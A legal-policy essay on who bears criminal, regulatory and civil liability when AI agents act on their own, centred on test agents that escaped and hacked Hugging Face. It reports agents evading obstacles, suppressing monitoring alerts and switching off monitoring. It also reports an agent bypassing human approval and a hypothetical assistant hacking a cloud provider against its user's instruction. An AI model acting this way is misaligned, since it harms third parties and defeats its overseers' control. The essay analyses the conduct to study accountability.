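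Crimes of negligence don't require the defendant to have noticed the risk. In 1999 an American appeals court upheld the conviction of Edward Hanousek, who supervised rail works in Alaska, after a digger operator hit an oil pipeline and polluted a river. Hanousek was off duty at home at the time. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to fix the problem. Offences like these would easily cover an AI developer's managers. But legislatures create them one field at a time, for oil spills, contaminated food or careless driving, and the main hacking statutes don't include any.

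### Why the hacking statutes fit badly

The most general offence in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. The Justice Department tells prosecutors that they must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI says it learned about the attack on Hugging Face only days later. Leonard Bailey, former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told CyberScoop that prosecutors should not look to the Act as it stands. The English offence also requires the defendant to know that the access is unauthorised, and Germany punishes only intentional hacking.

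Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, see more room for prosecution. One part of the Act covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly damages it. The lawyers argue that a company could meet this test by switching off a model's safeguards and telling it to hack in an environment connected to the outside world. But recklessness is enough only for the damage, and prosecutors would struggle to prove that the access was intentional.

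The precedents they cite have the same weakness. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across university and military computers and crashed many of them. An appeals court upheld his conviction even though he had not meant to cause damage, but he had meant the program to enter computers without permission. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a judge let a car owner's claim under the Act proceed after a remote software update that Porsche sent on purpose caused damage it had not intended.

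Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argues that the first company whose agents broke out could say it didn't know they were capable of it, but that nobody can say so after the third or fourth time. Suppose each test run carries a 1% chance that an agent escapes and breaks into a stranger's computer. A developer that makes 500 runs has a more than 99% chance of causing at least one break-in. But criminal courts usually ask what the defendant knew about a particular act. A construction firm that puts up towers for decades can be almost certain that a worker will die, yet it does not knowingly kill anyone. Kajunju's argument therefore supports a finding of recklessness much better than one of knowledge. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would avoid the problem by making developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, according to Stanciuc.

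Prosecutors must also show who accessed the computer. In the Perplexity ruling, the Ninth Circuit appeals court treated the shopper as the one who had accessed Amazon's site. It called the shopping agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes" (Ballard Spahr, 2026). The judges relied partly on the agent working through each user's own device. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the court treated California's hacking statute in the same way. The Hugging Face case had no outside user. OpenAI gave the agents their task, so on this reasoning the access was probably OpenAI's own. According to ZwillGen, the judges did not decide when a developer accesses a computer through an agent it controls. Even if a later court decides that point against developers, the intent required for the crime will still be missing.

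In June 2026 an executive order directed the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but an order cannot remove an element of the offence. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their reasons whenever they test with weaker safeguards. A record that describes the risk also proves that the company knew about it, so keeping one helps only if the company's precautions look reasonable.

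### Charging the company

Companies are easier to convict under American federal law than under most other legal systems. Under a 1909 Supreme Court decision about a railway's illegal rebates, a company is liable for crimes that its employees commit on the job and at least partly for its benefit. This holds even if the employee was junior and disobeyed instructions, and some courts add together what different employees knew. But as Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Operational Agency*, this approach still requires a guilty human whose intent the law can attribute to the company. If an agent broke into the computer and no employee meant it to, the law has no human intent to attribute.

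England starts from a narrower rule. In 1971 the House of Lords held that a supermarket chain was not criminally liable for a shop manager's mistake, because only the people who direct a company count as its mind. A 2023 statute made companies liable for economic crimes committed by their senior managers, and a government bill introduced in 2025 proposed extending this to all crimes. A company commits corporate manslaughter if the way its senior managers organised an activity was a gross breach of its duty of care and caused a death, so a hospital company whose badly managed AI agent killed a patient could be guilty even if no individual was. A large company can also be guilty of failing to prevent fraud by its employees and associates, but that offence probably doesn't cover fraud by an AI agent, because a person must commit the fraud.

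Dutch law suits AI agents better, because its courts ask whether attributing an act to the company is reasonable. In a 2003 case about the illegal spreading of slurry, the Dutch Supreme Court listed circumstances that support attribution, such as that the act was part of normal business, that the company benefited from it, or that the company had the power to prevent it and accepted it. Failing to take reasonable care can count as acceptance. Dutch courts can also infer a company's intent from its policies, and intent includes knowingly accepting a considerable chance of the result.

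The Hugging Face intrusion shows how this might work. According to a complaint described in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI's agents seized control of a software tool in the test environment on 26 June. OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents attacked Hugging Face three days later. If a Dutch developer had done this, a prosecutor could argue that the developer had knowingly accepted the chance of another escape. The developer would reply that it thought it had fixed the problem. The dispute would then be about evidence, whereas an American prosecutor might have no legal basis for a charge.

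In Germany only human beings can commit crimes, and a bill to punish companies more directly lapsed in 2021. Authorities can fine a company, normally up to €10 million plus whatever it gained, if a manager commits an offence connected with the business. Carelessly failing to supervise is such an offence if proper supervision would have prevented a violation or made it much harder. With many agents, the problem is poor supervision. But the rule applies only if there was a violation, and it is unclear whether a break-in that nobody intended counts as one.

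China's criminal law allows courts to fine companies and punish the responsible managers for listed crimes, which have included hacking since 2015. Hacking still requires intent. Another offence, created in 2015, avoids the need to prove intent to hack. A network service provider commits it if regulators order it to fix a security failing, it refuses, and serious harm follows, such as a damaging leak of users' data. Once the company has received the order, it can't claim that it didn't know about the risk.

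### Reading intent from conduct

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think it is a mistake to look for a mind inside an AI agent. Courts cannot observe a defendant's mental state, so they infer intent from conduct, and they also attribute intent to companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would apply the same approach to AI agents without making them legal persons. They write that "the AI is the means of attribution, not its target", so responsibility falls on a human or company.

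*When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) lists five things for a court to consider before it treats an agent's conduct as intentional: how far the agent went beyond its instructions, whether it kept pursuing a goal past obstacles, whether its designers meant people to trust it, whether anyone can explain its behaviour, and how risky the setting was. The paper recommends the list to litigators but warns that it is not a recognised legal test.

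Mukherjee and Chang propose rules about evidence. A court would treat an agent's pursuit of goals as a stand-in for intent, its ability to predict consequences as a stand-in for foresight, and its safeguards as a measure of the care people took. The court would then map who influenced what and divide the blame among the developer, the deployer, the user and any firm that adapted the model.

Both approaches give a clear answer about the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The agents got past one obstacle after another, and some described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical" in their reasoning, according to a report by the research nonprofit METR cited in the complaint. If a person had written that during a burglary, a jury would readily convict. The false homicide tip is harder to classify. Claude claimed to remember something it could not have seen, but it filled in only one form,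 as part of an invented exercise.

The company's guilt is much harder to establish from the agent's apparent intent. If an agent reliably gets around obstacles and has little to stop it, that is good evidence that its developer took too little care, but poor evidence that anyone at the company knew about a particular break-in. If the law still treated the agent's intent as the company's, a court would convict a careless company of deliberate hacking.

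Supporters can reply that American law already does something similar, since a company can be guilty of price-fixing by a salesperson who was told not to do it. This is a fair reply, but the salesperson is guilty too, and the company shares that guilt. Prosecutors would also need a statute before they could rely on the idea, because criminal courts can't extend an offence by analogy. Mukherjee and Chang's case studies come from tort, civil rights, constitutional law and antitrust, not from criminal trials.

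Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, define intentionality as a pattern of behaviour that includes purpose, foresight and coherence, and argue that it depends on how developers build a system. If so, there is good reason to hold developers responsible for it. But if prosecutors used an agent's written reasoning to prove intent, a developer could protect itself by keeping less of that reasoning, which would leave its safety staff with less to monitor.

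### Drivers and the machines they were watching

Prosecutors have already dealt with fatal crashes involving partly autonomous cars. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", and a grand jury later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal crash investigators mainly blamed Vasquez's inattention, but also criticised Uber's assessment of safety risks and supervision of test drivers.

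In December 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot left a motorway near Los Angeles, ran a red light and killed two people in another car. Prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, but not Tesla. He pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received probation.

Chinese courts take the same view of drivers. In a case that the Supreme People's Court published in early 2026 as guidance for other judges, a drunk man switched on his car's assisted driving, fitted a gadget that simulated hands on the wheel, and went to sleep in the passenger seat. The court held that he was still the driver and convicted him of dangerous driving. Regulators tightened the rules on how carmakers advertise and update such systems after a Xiaomi car that had been on assisted driving crashed in Anhui province in 2025, killing three students. In Shenzhen, the police hold the owner or manager responsible for traffic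 violations by a fully driverless car.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in Vasquez's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact. The term is only partly fair to the prosecutors, because Vasquez and Riad had a clear legal duty to watch the road, and the man in the passenger seat had deliberately defeated a safety check. But traffic law places few clear duties on the engineers behind the system, so an ordinary prosecution tends to reach only the driver. Civil courts can divide the blame. In August 2025 a jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible for another fatal Autopilot crash.

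When there is no driver, prosecutors may have nobody obvious to charge. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian who was trapped underneath it. The company later admitted giving federal regulators a false report about the crash and paid a criminal fine of $500,000. The crime was the false report, which was much easier to prove than a guilty mind behind the car's manoeuvre.

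AI agents usually resemble the Cruise taxi more than the Tesla. A coding agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, so a supervisor could hardly have stopped it. If legislatures made careless use of agents a crime, the easiest person to convict might be the engineer who left a network connection open, while the managers who set the schedule and the budget for safeguards went free. Britain has tried to prevent this for cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat will not be guilty of most driving offences while an approved system is driving. Regulators can penalise the company behind the system instead, and the company will commit a crime if it gives them false safety information.

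### The LASST lawsuit

No prosecutor has publicly charged OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, but a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued the company in San Francisco on 29 September 2026, asking a civil court to find that it broke a criminal statute. The suit appears to be the first public attempt to hold a developer liable for harm done by its rogue agents, according to CNBC's reporting in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

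Section 502 of California's Penal Code makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer system without permission, or to cause someone else to do so. California's Unfair Competition Law lets private parties sue over business practices that break other laws, even if nobody has been convicted. LASST therefore has to prove the violation only on the balance of probabilities. It seeks an order forbidding OpenAI to access computers without authorisation, including through its agents, but not damages. Hugging Face could sue for damages directly under section 502. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, said the nonprofit acted because Hugging Face had not.

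LASST alleges that the agents acted "knowingly" and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Its claim about the agents resembles Gervais and Nay's argument, and it cites the agents' own words as evidence, including one agent's description of the plan as "clearly infrastructure hacking". But the Ninth Circuit has just described an agent as a tool, and a tool can't act knowingly.

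The claim about the employees is more promising. By LASST's account, the agents had reached the internet by 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, and OpenAI restarted the tests after finding that the agents had taken over its software. California's attorney general makes a similar allegation of missed warnings in a separate suit, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). In federal law, wilful blindness means believing that something is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. LASST would probably have to show that somebody at OpenAI strongly suspected that the agents would enter other people's systems and chose not to check. Even gross carelessness would not be enough.

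LASST also relies on section 1714.46, which bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously. That helps if OpenAI argues that the agents, not the company, did the hacking. It doesn't help LASST prove knowledge, because OpenAI can argue, without relying on the agents' autonomy, that nobody there knew about the access.

LASST must first show that it lost money or property because of OpenAI's conduct. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing regulators and the public about the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, provided the time was not spent preparing for the lawsuit. LASST's work consists largely of bringing such cases, so OpenAI will presumably dispute that it lost anything in that sense.

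OpenAI has called the intrusion serious and the suit "completely without merit". As of early December 2026, the court has not publicly ruled on any part of the claim.

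## Regulators and attorneys general: general powers used on AI agents

LASST sued OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law and has to prove that it lost money or property because of OpenAI's conduct. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the same law about seven weeks later and doesn't have to prove any such loss, because the requirement applies only to private parties.

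People who would leave harm by AI agents to public enforcement argue that it can reach losses too small for private lawsuits. Suppose a developer's agents escape from a test and enter the systems of 500 organisations, and each organisation spends $3,000 on checking its servers and replacing passwords. The total loss is $1.5 million, but hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to recover $3,000. An attorney general can cover all 500 in one case. Officials can also demand documents before they decide whom to sue, and they can act against a dangerous practice before it hurts anyone. They rarely have to prove a guilty mind. A court order to change a practice also works against people who are too poor to pay damages.

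### What the general statutes require

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions, even if the company didn't intend to. A developer would easily meet this test if it advertised constant human monitoring of its agents but didn't provide it.

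The FTC can find a practice unfair even if no one made a false statement. It must show that the practice is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, that they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. Weighing injury against benefits resembles Learned Hand's test for negligence. The avoidance requirement is easier to meet when the injured person wasn't using the agent. An employee whose birth date an agent copied from an employer's records could have done nothing about it, whereas a user who ignored a clear warning perhaps could have.

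The closest precedent is the FTC's lawsuit against the Wyndham hotel group over its weak security. Hackers broke into Wyndham's computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and took the card details of more than 600,000 customers. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that poor security can be an unfair practice, even though no statute specifically required hotels to secure their data. A developer whose own agents break into a system has a weaker excuse than Wyndham, because no criminal came between its carelessness and the harm.

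The FTC's remedies are more limited. It usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, only for breaking a specific rule or an earlier order. In 2021 the Supreme Court ended the agency's usual way of getting consumers' money back. A first case therefore tends to end in an order, which often lasts twenty years and may require outside audits. Many state consumer laws copy the FTC's wording but allow fines for a first violation.

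Data protection law applies when an agent accesses personal records. Under the GDPR, European regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher, and order it to stop processing data. Italy's regulator issued such an order against OpenAI in March 2023, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. The GDPR's main duties apply to whoever decides why and how to process the data. OpenAI could argue that it never decided to collect the employee records its agents accessed in 2026. A regulator could reply that OpenAI chose the agents, their goal and their freedom to pursue it.

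### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 against OpenAI's operating company and the nonprofit foundation behind it. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of having "misled and endangered the public". The allegation of misleading the public mainly supports a claim of unfair competition, and the allegation of endangering it mainly supports a claim of public nuisance.

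California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A practice counts as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, and the state doesn't have to show that anyone relied on it. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI assured people that it tested its models in secure environments under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards during tests, broke its own internal policies, and continued despite evidence that its containment was inadequate. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the Attorney General also relies on OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

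To win, the state must tie the alleged deception to particular statements. OpenAI will probably argue that many of these are general aspirations that no reasonable person would take as guarantees. A claim that a test environment was isolated is much easier to prove false than a promise to develop AI responsibly.

A public nuisance, such as a blocked highway or a polluting factory, unreasonably interferes with a whole community's health, comfort or use of property. The state must show that OpenAI caused a substantial interference with a right the public shares, and that the harm outweighs the social value of what OpenAI was doing. The state treats both the way OpenAI tests its models and the break-in at Hugging Face as the nuisance. The California Attorney General argues that another escape could endanger "any product or service that relies on a computer system or internet connection".

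OpenAI can answer that its agents harmed separate organisations in different ways, and that a possible future escape isn't a nuisance today. The state's best evidence against the second argument is OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times, which makes the risk look continuous.

Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable because they or firms they had taken over had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, knowing it was dangerous. They settled for $305 million. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2024) let some school districts' nuisance claims against social media companies go ahead. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, refusing to extend nuisance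 to the sale of a lawful product. California's claim avoids that objection because OpenAI's agents did the damage during its own tests, not in the hands of its customers, which makes OpenAI more like the polluting factory than the paint company.

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to end the nuisance, change its practices, give up its profits from the practices the state objects to, and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. OpenAI would owe at most $200,000 if a judge counted 80 losses of control, but up to $2.5 billion if the judge counted a million Californians who saw a misleading statement. Judges have a lot of discretion over the count and the amount per violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

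An order to change OpenAI's testing could matter more than the money, but judges normally grant one only if the conduct is likely to continue or recur. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that since the incident the company had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. Pusateri said OpenAI will keep sharing information with Bonta's office.

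OpenAI's complaint that California has singled it out has some basis, though a company can rarely defend itself by showing that others did the same. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that METR has told Congress many leading developers mostly rely on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. Four days before California sued, four nonprofits used the same law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

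Bonta's experience also shows the limits of subpoenas. He subpoenaed OpenAI in September and says he received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A company can object that a subpoena is too broad or would expose trade secrets, and the state must then ask a judge to enforce it. Even so, OpenAI admitted the 80 losses of control to Bonta's office, and no private victim is known to have obtained as much from the company.

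Bonta has another source of power because OpenAI began as a charity. When it restructured in 2025, he agreed not to oppose the change in return for binding commitments. These require an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The state can enforce the commitments without an AI statute, but it has no such agreement with developers that were never charities.

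### Other states and the FTC

Fifteen other attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in early August. They told it to preserve documents, stop the tests until it could show they were safe, and protect employees who reported wrongdoing, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The letter, quoted in MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026), relied on consumer protection and data privacy laws but had no legal force. Alabama followed it with a subpoena, according to MLex's *OpenAI facing investigation by Alabama AG into AI-driven Hugging Face hack* (2026).

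Consumer law fits this case poorly because Hugging Face wasn't OpenAI's customer in the test. Officials therefore tend to look for customers whom OpenAI misled about safety. This gives developers an incentive to promise less, since a company that never described its testing would be harder to sue for deception, even if its tests were more dangerous.

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the intrusion. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) concerns ChatGPT's effects on users, including children, and also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among the complaint's ten counts. The state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages and profits (PPC Land, 2026).

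Part of the suit could apply to agents, although the suit isn't about them. The Florida Attorney General objects that OpenAI's advertisements don't disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and quotes a claim that ChatGPT can "effortlessly plan and book travel itineraries". If Florida wins on that point, the traveller whose agent booked flights for the wrong month would have a useful precedent.

Florida said it was making no federal claims, presumably to keep the case in state court. But by August the case was before a federal judge, and OpenAI was trying to keep it away from a state jury, according to AInauten's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*.

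The FTC began its own inquiry in the summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The FTC has not announced a case against Anthropic or OpenAI, but Anthropic has said that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

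### Export controls as a licence

The most drastic use of a general power in 2026 came on 12 June, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The case involved neither consumers nor an injury, and the models returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

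Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018 mainly to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign adversaries. The Commerce Department can require a licence for a controlled item, sometimes by writing to a single company instead of publishing a rule. Giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. A developer that can't reliably tell which users of its online model are foreign may therefore have to withdraw the model from everyone.

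Anthropic couldn't sell its best models until the government agreed, although no statute requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model to Americans. An executive order issued in June set up a voluntary system for the government to examine leading models before release, but it expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

Export controls can prevent harm directly, while a damages claim can do so only indirectly. But they give developers little guidance about how much safety is enough. The administration was still refusing to publish information about its testing framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Courts offer limited help, because the 2018 Act exempts most decisions under it from ordinary judicial review.

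### Europe's express powers

The AI Act has given the European Commission explicit powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, and order a developer to fix, restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and keep the models secure. Because the Act sets out these duties in advance and the EU's courts can review the fines, a developer in Europe knows more about its legal position than Anthropic did in June.

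According to Reuters, citing Bloomberg, the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026 over break-ins both have disclosed. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't reach the tests involved, The Next Web reports in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. That exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but an accidental escape from a simulated environment isn't obviously that kind of test.

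The Commission can reply that the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to address risks from "development" as well as from sale and use. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The argument is strongest for a model already on sale in Europe and weakest for the prototype that took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, since OpenAI never meant to release it.

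The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the article on fines took effect only in August 2026, after the July intrusion. OpenAI could object to a fine for what happened in July, so the Commission may have a stronger case if it can show that poor safeguards continued into August.

### Discretion and politics

A victim who sues can insist that a court decide the claim, but nobody can force an attorney general to sue. Most American attorneys general are elected, and many later run for governor. This can make them eager to take on well-known companies and less interested in a coding agent that ruins a dozen small firms. Concern about OpenAI crosses party lines, since Bonta is a Democrat and the fifteen who wrote the August letter are Republicans.

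Federal policy can change with the administration, so developers deciding how much to spend on safety can't rely on it lasting. In 2024 the FTC ordered Rytr, an AI writing service, to stop offering a tool that could generate fake customer reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, arguing that a tool isn't illegal merely because someone might use it for fraud. Ferguson became chairman in 2025, and President Trump removed the agency's two Democratic commissioners that March. In December the FTC cancelled the order, calling it a burden on AI innovation.

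State enforcement makes this less of a problem, because fifty attorneys general are unlikely to lose interest at the same time. Congress could weaken state enforcement by overriding state law, and 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress in November 2025 to oppose a federal bar on state AI laws. Such a bar would probably affect general consumer and nuisance law less than statutes written for AI.

### What victims receive

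Public enforcement does little for people who have already lost money. California's suit seeks penalties and profits but not damages for Hugging Face. Under a Californian law in force since 2024, profits that the attorney general recovers for unfair competition go into a fund for victims of consumer fraud. That fund would be little use to a company whose servers OpenAI's agents broke into. In the example of the 500 organisations, a $10 million penalty would be several times their combined loss, but each could still be $3,000 worse off. A public case can help victims if it uncovers documents they can use in their own lawsuits.

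### How far courts let old powers stretch

American courts have become less willing to let federal agencies find large new powers in old statutes. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide questions of vast economic and political significance. The FTC could probably still act against a developer for leaving a test network open. It would face much more resistance if it used the ban on unfair practices to decide which models a developer may train. The 2022 rule doesn't bind state attorneys general, who answer to their own states' courts.

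Orders also have to be specific. The FTC ordered LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory that had exposed patients' records, to adopt a reasonable security programme. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw the order out because it didn't make clear what LabMD had to do. An order to contain AI agents adequately would have the same defect. A ban on live internet connections during hacking tests would be clear enough to enforce, but the FTC would need engineers to draft such rules and would have to rewrite them whenever developers changed how they test.

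## When everyone took care: who bears the loss

A fine goes to a state, so the engineering firm needs its own claim to recover its $4 million. In common-law countries, that usually means showing that somebody was careless, and perhaps nobody was. Suppose the freight company sensibly limited what its agent could reach, and the developer installed the $40,000 safeguard that cut the chance of a deletion from 2% to 0.5%. About one in two hundred such customers will still have an agent that destroys a stranger's data. Residual loss is the harm that still occurs when everyone has taken reasonable care, and here it comes to an expected $20,000 per customer. The engineering firm bears that loss under negligence, while strict liability moves it to the developer or the freight company.

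### Why some lawyers see a gap

The gap looks worst when an agent is compared with a human worker. If a clerk at the freight company had knowingly used a stranger's key to delete a stranger's records, the clerk would have committed a crime and a tort, and the company would probably have been vicariously liable. When an agent does the same thing, no human had the guilty mind that the hacking statutes require, no employee committed a wrong for which the company could be liable, and nobody was careless. Gabriel Weil described this situation to Bloomberg, saying that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, with no one liable.

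Weil makes the argument more fully in a July 2026 manuscript, which the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan quotes and disputes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Weil argues that some failures come from behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, so a court cannot identify a missing precaution and "negligence doctrine has no purchase". In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the practising lawyer Hawthorne also questions whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk to third parties. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004, when learning machines were much less capable. IMDA's group in Singapore listed responsibility for unforeseeable agent actions among three areas for further study.

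Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find that the decision to release an agent was itself careless. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that a club that cannot play on a ground without substantial risk should not play there at all. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to take. An AI developer who told a jury that it could not have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour would therefore have a poor defence, and might even face punitive damages for releasing the model anyway.

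This is a good answer for an agent that should never have been sold. It helps the engineering firm less, because the freight company's agent may well be worth using despite the 0.5%. Stone lost her case because the chance of a ball hitting anyone on that road was so small that the club had not been careless.

### What each rule does to care and to use

Suppose that strict liability would fall on the developer, and that every victim sues and can prove its case. These are the expected costs per customer:

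| | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's cost without the safeguard | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Developer's cost with the safeguard | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Loss left with strangers once the safeguard is in place | $20,000 | Nothing |

The developer installs the safeguard under either rule because doing so saves it money. In theory, then, strict liability makes the developer pay more without making it more careful.

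In practice, negligence and strict liability can lead to different results, because negligence depends on what a court can find out. Suppose the developer could also have its staff review the agent's riskier actions for $8,000 per customer, which would cut the chance of a deletion from 0.5% to 0.2% and prevent $12,000 in expected harm. Skipping the review is careless, but a victim might never learn that it was possible. Under strict liability the developer would pay for the review anyway, since it saves $12,000 in expected damages. The rules can also differ in how they affect research. A developer with a hundred customers might spend $600,000 inventing a better permission check that would halve the remaining risk and prevent $1 million in expected harm. Courts hardly ever call it careless not to have invented something, so under negligence the developer would bear the whole cost and gain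 nothing.

Strict liability also changes how widely people use agents. Suppose the agent is worth $50,000 to the freight company. After paying for the safeguard, the company is $10,000 better off, so it uses the agent, even though doing so exposes strangers to an expected loss of $20,000. Under strict liability, the developer would add that $20,000 to the price and the company would stop using the agent. A company that gained $90,000 from the agent would keep it under either rule.

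Economists have long made this point about driving. A careful lorry driver who takes a longer route for the scenery puts more pedestrians at risk, but courts would not call the detour negligent. Strict liability would make the driver weigh the scenery against the risk to pedestrians.

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that an agent's benefits also reach people who never pay for it. If the freight company's use of the agent saved its customers $15,000 that the company could not charge for, society would gain $5,000 overall, but strict liability would still end the agent's use. Weil would respond by subsidizing useful AI through grants, tax credits or prizes. Ramakrishnan doubts that governments could aim subsidies precisely enough. A developer with a generous grant would still train its model to refuse questions about medicine doses if it had to pay for every overdose that followed an answer.

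Many of Ramakrishnan's examples concern people who misuse a helpful model, such as a novice who learns to code from it and then robs a cryptocurrency wallet. These examples are less persuasive when the agent itself breaks in, because nobody benefits from an agent's willingness to use a stranger's key.

The more serious difficulty is bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than a trillion dollars in assets that can release a model in two ways. One has a 1% chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage, and the other is more profitable but has a 1% chance of causing five trillion. Under strict liability either accident would ruin the developer, so it might as well choose the more profitable way. Under negligence it has a reason to choose the safer way, because a jury might then find that it took reasonable care. The same problem arises on a small scale with a judgment-proof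 user, one too poor to pay damages. So strict liability looks most attractive for losses like the engineering firm's, which a large company can easily pay.

### A midnight booking, under fault and under strict liability

IMDA's group tested both rules on its hypothetical personal assistant, whose terms left users responsible for unexpected actions. Company Y sells the assistant, which operates a computer as a person would. A customer, Alice, keeps her card details in a document stored with cloud provider Z, and tells the assistant to ask her before doing anything sensitive. She asks it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance then, so the assistant hacks into Z's servers to get the document. The hack causes Z more downtime and makes other customers' documents public, which leads to identity theft. The assistant's written reasoning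 shows that it recognised this was Alice's decision but went ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up.

The group had heard of a similar real case. An agent had fixed a bug and needed approval from a company's head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone, so it bypassed the approval step and released the fix.

Z and the identity-theft victims would have trouble with the first step of a negligence claim, showing that Y owed them a duty of care. The harm to them was foreseeable, but the group doubted that Y's relationship with them was close enough, since Y would then owe a duty to the whole world. The best argument for a duty was that companies sell these products for use at scale, and people already expect the companies to keep patching flaws.

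It is also hard to find a breach:

- The model's developer should have trained it to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and should have told Y where those safeguards were weak.
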